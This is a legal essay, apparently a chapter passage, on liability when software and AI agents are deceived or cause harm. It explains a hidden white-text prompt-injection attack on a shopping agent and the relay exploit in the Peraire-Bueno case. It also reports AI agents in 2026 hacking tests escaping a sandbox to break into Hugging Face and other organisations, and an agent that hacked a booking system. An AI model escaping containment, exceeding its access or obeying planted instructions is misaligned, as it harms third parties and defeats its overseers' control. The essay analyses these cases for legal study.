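English judges long understood deception as making a person believe something false. Machines have no beliefs, so it seemed that nobody could deceive them. This left a gap in the law as businesses replaced cashiers with machines. Someone who typed another person's card details into a website, where software alone approved the sale, might not be guilty of obtaining property by deception. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison*, a 2004 extradition case, the High Court said the prevailing view was still that a machine could not be deceived.

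Theft could fill part of the gap, because it requires no deception. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), an Australian man had closed his bank account but kept the card. He used it to take A$200 from a cash machine that was offline and would pay anyone with a card and the right code. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny, an older form of theft. It held that the bank had not consented to the withdrawal just by programming the machine in a way that made it possible. But theft was of little help when the machine supplied a service, such as a parking space, because a service is not property.

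Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, a person can now make a false representation by submitting it in any form to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The offence no longer requires anyone to be deceived, so it does not matter whether a machine can believe a false statement.

The Act did not change the tort of deceit, which still requires that the claimant was misled. If a company's software paid a false insurance claim that no employee saw, the company might therefore do better to sue in unjust enrichment, which does not require proof of a lie.

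### The Peraire-Bueno case

American federal law has no provision like section 2(5), and prosecutors recently lost a major case about a trick played on software. The defendants, brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 at the expense of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions.

Computers called validators add transactions to Ethereum in batches called blocks. Many validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialised builders choose and order the transactions. A relay passes the blocks from builders to validators. It is supposed to keep each block's contents secret until the validator has signed a valid header, which summarises the block, so that the validator cannot exploit other people's trades.

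The brothers' targets were "sandwich bots", which make money by trading immediately before and after somebody else's order. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes the scheme:

1. The brothers placed eight bait orders, and the bots bundled their own trades around them into a block.
2. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero.
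3. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents of the block.
4. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own, which left the bots holding tokens they could not sell on as planned. In one example from the trial, a bot had just swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences. DL News reported a dispute at the trial over the mental state required for guilt, with the prosecution arguing that the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know their conduct was illegal. The jury could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

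On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found that the false fields were not material because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay would have released the block whatever they contained. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that she also described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg. In 2025 another judge had overturned Eisenberg's convictions over an exploit of the trading platform Mango Markets. The brothers' acquittal is final because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a hung jury.

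Clarke did not decide that software cannot be deceived. If anything, her reasoning suggests that it can, since she asked how the false fields affected a recipient that was a program. A false entry that the relay did check might have been material. She also left open whether the brothers had committed a crime that prosecutors did not charge.

The case might have gone differently in England, where the prosecution would not have needed to show that the false fields had any effect. It would still have had to prove that a zero in a data field was a representation and that the brothers were dishonest, neither of which would be easy in a market where traders all use software to outwit one another.

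### AI agents that follow hidden instructions

AI agents can be tricked in a way that older software could not. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents as it works, and may mistake text in them for an instruction from its user. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a kettle, and one shop's page contains an instruction for AI agents to send $500 to a certain account. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so people can't see it, but the agent reads it and sends the money.

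In England this looks like fraud. A bare command is neither true nor false, but section 2(5) also covers anything that implies a representation. Text disguised as an instruction from the user, or from someone else entitled to give one, implies that the user wants the payment. American prosecutors could argue that the hidden text was material because, unlike the brothers' zeros, it changed what the software did.

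Whether the transfer is also theft is less certain. If the agent is a tool that the attacker has taken over, the attacker made the transfer and appropriated the money, as in the *Osman* telex case. If the agent's payment counts as the user's own, *Briggs* suggests that there was no theft. Prosecutors can avoid the question by charging fraud.

The attacker may also be guilty of unauthorised access to a computer. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits this offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Planting text that makes another person's AI agent open a bank account and use it seems to meet this definition. The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply because much depends on whether the user or the attacker "accesses" the account.

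### Whose access it is when an AI agent logs in

A federal appeals court addressed part of that question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can shop for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts at their direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. In March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a ban until trial. It reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and relied on an earlier decision that a platform can shut out a third party even when users have given that party their passwords.

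On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the court's holding that, on the facts presented, the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal statute or, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) add, under California's similar law. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The decision concerned only the injunction, so it did not resolve Amazon's lawsuit.

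The ruling treats the AI agent much as criminal law treats a tool. It does not protect the user in example B who orders an agent into a stranger's account, because that user has no permission to be there either. An attacker who uses prompt injection might argue under the ruling that the victim accessed the account, but the court's reasoning depended on the user's direction, and in an attack the critical direction comes from somebody else. An AI agent that works all night towards a vague goal also differs from an assistant that shops on request, and *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding.

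### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, partly by misusing one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, retells the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned about his colleagues. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews at a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. They then gave him a coding test that contained malicious software.

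On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

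By this account, the attackers reached the AI tool through a computer they already controlled, so this is a conventional case of unauthorised access and theft. The fake recruiter also committed fraud under English law, because he lied to the engineer to gain property, even though the engineer handed over no money. The hijacked tool may have made the attack easier, but prosecutors would not need a new legal theory to charge the attackers. The obstacle is that the attackers may be in a country that will not extradite them.

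Binance has therefore concentrated on the assets. According to its report, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that Binance later obtained an order from a court in Abu Dhabi freezing assets of up to $6.5 billion, including funds in identified wallets. English courts also grant freezing orders against "persons unknown". Such an order stops the money from moving if it is held by a bank or exchange that will obey the order, but the victim must still prove a right to get the money back.

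### Who bears the loss when nobody can find the fraudster

Most victims cannot trace their money across the world. Whether they recover it depends largely on payment rules, which distinguish payments the customer authorised from those somebody else made.

If a criminal uses stolen login details, the bank usually bears the loss. A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer pays at most £35 unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report the problem promptly, but the limit rises if they delay. The stranger in example B could therefore probably recover nearly all of the $50,000 from the bank, if the account was a personal one.

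Victims who were tricked into paying, like the company in example C, are in a weaker position. The UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) that a bank has no general duty to refuse a customer's clear instruction on the ground that the customer may be the victim of a fraud. Mrs Philipp had sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates after a fraudster persuaded her that she was helping an investigation.

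Since October 2024, however, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many of these victims. The rules protect consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. They cover up to £85,000 per claim for bank transfers within the UK, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules do not cover cryptocurrency transfers.

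If the company in example C is small enough and paid a UK account, it should get back up to £85,000. A convincing imitation of the director's voice would make it hard for the bank to prove that the company was grossly negligent, though ignoring a specific warning from the bank might be enough. If the company has thirty employees, or the account was abroad, it will probably bear the loss. Arup would have had no claim under these rules, both because it was too large and because the accounts it paid were abroad.

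American law gives victims less protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not normally protect consumers who were deceived into sending the money themselves, and it does not protect businesses at all. Most business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. Under that article, a company generally bears the loss from a payment that its own authorised employee ordered, so the company in example C could not make its bank pay merely because the voice was fake.

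A company tricked into paying the wrong account cannot easily recover the money from the bank that received it. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a company paid more than $550,000 into an account that did not belong to the supplier it named. A federal appeals court held that the credit union was not liable unless it actually knew that the name and account number did not match.

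Neither country's payment rules require the social network where a fraudster found a victim, or the company that sold the voice program, to reimburse anybody. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would make online platforms liable to payment firms if the platforms knew of fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A cryptocurrency exchange may choose to cover its customers' losses, as Binance has promised to do. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the exchange had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

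Payments by a tricked AI agent are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. A customer who asked the agent to buy a kettle never agreed to send $500 to a stranger, which suggests that the payment was unauthorised. The bank will answer that the customer gave the agent access to the account and that the instruction arrived in the usual way. The result may depend on the permission the customer gave. The customer has a good case if the agent had to ask before each payment and did not, while the bank has a good case if the customer let the agent spend up to $1,000 without asking.

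## Crimes charged when nobody intended the harm

In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. With no user who wanted the intrusion, a prosecutor would have to charge somebody for running the risk of it. Criminal law allows such charges fairly often when a person dies, but seldom when the only loss is data or money.

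### The 2026 intrusions

The most serious intrusion began when OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and left other safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the exercises.

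Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face using login details found online and flaws they discovered in its systems. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the agents obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

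The technical report also describes several earlier warnings:

- On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to attack Artifactory in order to reach the internet, and failed.
- By 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around that time an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it was not allowed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that they did not need to stop it.
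- On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day, the agents began escaping through a different flaw. OpenAI did not connect its tests to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing, that a Meta model hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access, and that Google made a similar disclosure. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) says the Australian government did not hear of it until September.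 The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by early October.

### Official responses so far

American officials have mostly turned to civil law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls violated consumer protection law. A coalition of 15 states then demanded information from the company, saying it might have broken state and federal laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

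On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

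In mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the OpenAI intrusions. Florida has opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in a 2025 mass shooting.

### The wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The obvious federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from it.

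Prosecutors would find "without authorization" the easiest element to prove. Hugging Face had not let OpenAI's agents into its private systems, and finding a leaked password does not give anyone permission to use it.

"Accesses" is harder to establish because a person must have done the accessing, and the agents cannot be defendants. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit held that the user of an AI assistant had accessed the website. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, in the same circuit, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face through its agents. But nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's users had sent the assistant to Amazon.

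The main obstacle to prosecution is the word "intentionally", which Congress substituted for "knowingly" in 1986 so that the offence would not cover people who accidentally access somebody else's files. OpenAI intended its agents to hack, but only the practice targets in the test. Transferred intent doesn't help the prosecution, because it requires a guilty intention to begin with. A man who sends a drone to attack one woman and hits another had such an intention, but breaking into your own practice target is lawful.

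"Knowingly" appears in neighbouring offences. One requires the defendant to access a computer knowingly and with intent to defraud. Another requires the defendant to knowingly cause the transmission of a program or command and, by doing so, intentionally cause damage. OpenAI's staff knew that the agents were sending commands but, by the company's account, did not know that any were reaching Hugging Face's servers.

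The Act also makes it a crime to recklessly damage a computer, but only if the person intentionally accessed it without authorization. The offence is a felony if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000. Someone who only recklessly allowed software to enter the computer does not commit this offence, however great the damage.

Former prosecutors disagree about what this means for the AI companies. Tucker quotes Michael Zweiback, former head of a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, as saying that the Justice Department could use existing statutes against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say any of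 the companies intended the intrusions, and expected it to be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to them. Sid Mody, who also prosecuted cybercrime, said the matter could go "a bunch of different ways".

The wording of the Act supports Raj's view. Zweiback's theory would need a different statute or worse conduct by the company, such as learning that its agents were inside a stranger's network and letting them continue. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after an alert on 19 July. It also does not appear to have been deliberately ignorant, because staff investigated the earlier alerts, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from one of them.

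The federal government has shown little interest in bringing a test case. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, it would not investigate careless testing. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader position, saying that the Justice Department would investigate if anyone associated with AI violated criminal law.

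English prosecutors would face much the same difficulty. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent. A more serious offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the defendant must still have known that the act was unauthorised.

Legislatures could change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the American statute to "AI agent operators". An analysis for lawyers on Mondaq suggests reducing the mental element of some crimes to gross or ordinary negligence, or removing it. Removing it would make developers criminally liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, which is hard to justify for an offence punishable by prison.

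### When carelessness is already a crime

Prosecutors have more options when somebody dies. The *Model Penal Code* classifies causing a death recklessly as manslaughter and causing one through criminal negligence as negligent homicide. In England, gross negligence manslaughter requires a serious and obvious risk of death and a breach of duty bad enough for a jury to consider it criminal. If OpenAI's agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, prosecutors would not have needed to prove that anybody intended the break-in.

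No prosecution of an AI developer has tested these offences, so the best guides are cases about cars and dogs.

### Ford's acquittal over the Pinto

In August 1978 a van hit the back of a Ford Pinto on an Indiana highway. The fuel tank burst, and the fire killed three teenage girls. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security, the prosecution argued that executives knew about the flaw in the tank and disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

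Just Security reasonably takes the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to convict a manufacturer, but the jury was answering a narrow question. Ford had built the car years before the relevant part of Indiana's statute took effect on 1 July 1978, so the prosecution had to show that Ford was reckless in failing to repair the car or warn its owners in the 41 days between that date and the crash. Ford had already agreed to a recall. The judge also excluded many of Ford's internal documents, and the defence argued that a collision at that speed would have burst the tank of any comparable small car. A jury that could consider the design decision itself, with all the documents, might have reached a different verdict.

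### The dogs in *People v. Knoller*

Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two very large Presa Canario dogs in their San Francisco flat. In January 2001, while Knoller was with them, the dogs killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway. People had repeatedly told Knoller the dogs were dangerous and advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. Knoller admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them through the building without muzzles.

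The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter and keeping a mischievous animal that killed someone. The murder charge rested on implied malice, a mental state more serious than ordinary recklessness. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge because he thought it required Knoller to have known of a high probability of death. The Court of Appeal held instead that disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. In 2007 the California Supreme Court rejected both tests and required "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another". Another judge then reinstated the murder conviction, and Knoller received 15 years to life. Noel, who was not there when the dogs attacked, was convicted of involuntary manslaughter but never charged with murder.

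Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison after the 2026 intrusions. He told Tucker that a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it. The civil rule for dangerous animals is close to this and does not depend on fault. To convict the owner of a serious crime, though, the prosecution would also have to prove what the owner knew about the tiger and the cage.

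### Uber's test car and a Tesla on Autopilot

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on a single test driver to step in. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

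In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S came off a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system sold to the public. There were signs instructing drivers to slow down near the end of the freeway, and the car's data showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad but not Tesla, and he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation.

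These outcomes show whom prosecutors think they can convict, but they have limited legal authority. A decision not to prosecute binds nobody, and a plea leaves the legal arguments untested.

### Why some defendants were convicted

Knoller had received many specific warnings about the same two dogs. Knowing only that large dogs sometimes bite would not have been enough. Uber presumably knew that a test car could hit a pedestrian. Days before the crash, a manager had also emailed executives to complain of frequent accidents and poorly trained drivers, but Arizona's prosecutor still saw no crime.

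Prosecutors also need to identify a precaution that the defendant could easily have taken. Knoller could have used a muzzle, and Vasquez and Riad could have watched the road. It is harder to say what an engineer should have done when a safer design has drawbacks of its own. Uber, for example, could have argued that emergency braking might stop the car for no reason.

Personal control matters too. Knoller, Vasquez and Riad were each with the dog or in the car when it killed someone, and each was responsible for controlling it. In a large company, one employee may see the warning, another may choose the design and a third may approve the budget, so perhaps no single person was reckless. Whether their knowledge can be combined to establish a guilty mind for the company is a separate question of corporate attribution.

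OpenAI's position before the attack falls somewhere between Uber's and Knoller's. It had specific warnings, including the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it could have kept its hacking tests off for longer. But the warnings mostly concerned damage inside its own network, and OpenAI did fix the flaws it had found. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was. California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Even if that is right, it shows only that OpenAI should have realised the danger, while recklessness requires proof that somebody actually did.

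### Whether earlier incidents make later ones reckless

Recklessness depends on awareness, so conduct that was once innocent can become reckless as the risk becomes known. Before July 2026, the head of a laboratory might honestly have said it had not occurred to them that an agent could escape from a sandbox into another company's servers, but that would be very hard to believe now. The companies' own reports describe how the agents got out, and the incident of 8 May involved a spreadsheet exercise, so a developer cannot safely assume that only hacking tests carry the risk.

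The reports also make it easier to prove that precautions were feasible. OpenAI has said it is introducing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. American rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using such improvements to prove that a company was at fault in the incident that prompted them, but they do not bar that evidence in a case about a later incident. A company that skipped those precautions in 2027 would therefore struggle to argue that they were impractical.

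Just Security suggests that a developer might be prosecuted for choosing not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards after repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm. It considers such a prosecution unlikely now but expects the risk to grow as people understand these systems better.

Someone who disregards a known risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified and, under the *Model Penal Code*, if disregarding it is a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. Testing dangerous models has a benefit, since developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. A laboratory that tests behind strong barriers and stops at the first sign of trouble is therefore unlikely to be reckless, even though it knows something could still go wrong.

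In England, a defendant's actual knowledge matters even for gross negligence manslaughter. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed a condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the facts she knew did not reveal a serious and obvious risk of death, although a proper examination would have. A developer who never looked at the monitoring logs might benefit from the same reasoning, which is an uncomfortable result. A developer who had read about a fatal escape at another company and was running the same test in the same way would find it much harder to rely on *Rose*.

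Even a clearly reckless developer could be convicted only of an offence for which recklessness is enough. The main computer crimes would still not cover a second intrusion like the one at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt. Past incidents are likely to matter sooner in civil cases, where carelessness is enough.

### The agent told to raise the balance

In one version of example B, the user told the AI agent only to raise the balance, and overnight it moved $50,000 from a stranger's account. The user has probably committed no crime by the time they wake up.

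Recklessness is not enough for theft, either in England or under the *Model Penal Code*. A user who gave the order knowing that AI agents sometimes break rules may have been foolish, but did not intend to take a stranger's money. The federal computer charge fails, as in OpenAI's case, because the user never intended the agent to enter the stranger's account.

The result changes if the user gave the vague instruction to cover a real intention to steal. A jury can infer that intention from the circumstances, and the size of the request would be good evidence. A user can lawfully add $50 to an account overnight, for example by moving money from their own savings, but there are very few lawful ways to turn $200 into $50,200 in that time. A user who added "I don't care whose money it is" would be guilty on ordinary principles, because an intention to take money from whichever victim the agent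 finds is still an intention to steal.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar incident on a smaller scale in Australia. A user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The request alone does not prove that he wanted this, because the agent could have waited for a cancellation. If he made the same request again after learning what the agent had done, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case.

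The user in example B is at greater risk of criminal liability after waking up. If the user sees the $50,000, realises that it must be somebody else's and decides to keep it, the user now has a guilty mind. For the purposes of theft, English law treats money received by another's mistake as still belonging to that other person if the recipient is obliged to return it. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1983)*, the Court of Appeal applied this rule to a policewoman whose employer had overpaid her by bank transfer. The rule should apply here too, because the stranger's bank mistook the agent's instruction for its customer's. American prosecutors could argue that spending the money exercises unlawful control over another person's property.

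A separate English offence, dishonestly retaining a wrongful credit, may not apply here, although it seems to fit the situation. The credit must derive from theft, fraud, blackmail or stolen goods. If the user was innocent overnight, nobody committed any of those crimes, because software cannot commit them. A user who calls the bank as soon as the money appears commits neither offence, but must still return the money.

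## Makers and suppliers whose devices are used by criminals

The fraudster in example C used a voice program sold by a company. If nobody can reach the fraudster, victims and prosecutors may turn to that company, but supplying something that a criminal later uses is not normally a crime. Prosecutors usually have to show that the supplier was an accomplice or a conspirator, which depends on what the supplier intended.

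### Helping with a crime and agreeing to one

Under US federal law, a person is an accomplice to a crime only if they take an active step, even a small one, to further it and intend it to succeed, as the Supreme Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). An accomplice is guilty of the crime itself and can receive the same sentence as the person who carried it out.

A conspirator agrees with someone else to commit a crime and intends that one of them will do it. Suppliers rarely make such an agreement explicitly, so prosecutors ask the jury to infer it from how the supplier treated the customer. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed, and had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. In *United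 States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court had refused to treat people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy, because anyone can buy sugar and no evidence showed that the sellers knew of the conspiracy.

Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough to make a supplier an accomplice, because nearly every large supplier knows that. A phone company can be certain that a few of its millions of customers are planning robberies. If that knowledge made it an accomplice, it would have to listen to everybody's calls or close down.

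A supplier is more likely to be liable if it knows that a particular customer is committing crimes. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a man who ran a telephone answering service in California knew that several of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that this did not make him a conspirator. It would have been more willing to infer intent if he had charged them inflated prices, if his service had no lawful use, or if they had made up an unusually large part of his business. The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for a serious crime, such as when an operator knows that kidnappers are using the line to collect a ransom. *Lauria* may therefore be little help to an AI company whose staff knew that a particular user was planning a murder and kept serving that user.

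English law is harder on suppliers, because it does not require them to want the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), Mr Justice Devlin gave the example of a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will use it for murder. The seller is an accomplice even if he cares only about the price. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence for people to do something capable of assisting a crime if they believe that someone will commit the crime and that their conduct will assist it. Read literally, the offence might cover a company that is sure one of its many customers will commit fraud, but the Act provides a defence for people who acted reasonably.

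### Backpage and FedEx

Two American prosecutions show how much more than knowledge a prosecutor needs. Just Security compares them in detail.

Backpage.com was a classified advertising website. The Justice Department seized it in 2018, called it the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads, and charged seven people involved in running it. The main charge required an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing the ads, and told advertisers how to reword them to get past the site's moderators. The company also allegedly capped the number of alerts it sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children, pursued the prostitution market when its rival Craigslist closed its adult section, and used contractors abroad to create ads.

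The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and the marketing director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In November 2023 a jury convicted Scott Spear, the executive vice president, and John Brunst, the chief financial officer, of conspiring to facilitate prostitution and of money laundering. It convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey on one count of money laundering and acquitted two managers who had supervised ad moderation. Spear and Brunst each received ten years in prison, and Lacey received five.

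In 2014, prosecutors brought drug charges against FedEx for carrying medicines sold by online pharmacies, which supplied controlled drugs to people who had only filled in an online questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx that this was illegal, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning of arrests and convictions. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial before a judge, Charles Breyer. He reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. He also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without giving a reason.

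Just Security identifies three differences that may explain the outcomes:

- How specific the help was. Backpage staff rewrote individual ads, while FedEx carried parcels.
- Whom it served. Advice on disguising an offer of prostitution is useful only to people selling it, but FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else.
- Whether the business was built around crime. Backpage designed its site and strategy to profit from prostitution ads. The online pharmacies were a small fraction of FedEx's trade.

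These factors are a sensible guide, but they come from one set of convictions and one abandoned trial, and no court has adopted them as a test. The first factor also calls for some caution, because the two Backpage managers who were acquitted worked more closely with the ads than the chief financial officer did.

### Federal policy on "neutral tools"

Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told software developers in August 2025 that those who make neutral tools without criminal intent should generally not be responsible for others' misuse of them. "Merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime," he said. An open-source contributor would be liable only if they specifically intended to assist a crime or joined a conspiracy.

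Galeotti was talking about cryptocurrency, but he described the law as technology neutral, and Just Security reasonably expects the department to treat AI developers similarly. The speech mostly restates existing law on accomplices and does not define a neutral tool. A later administration could take a different view, and state prosecutors don't have to follow the speech.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

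Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, had consulted ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that Ikner had asked what type of gun to use, what ammunition went with it and when he would find more people on campus. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) adds that Ikner asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

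Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. In the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), he said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". His office relies on a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be guilty as a principal. It subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and charts of its senior managers and ChatGPT staff. Uthmeier later extended the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT.

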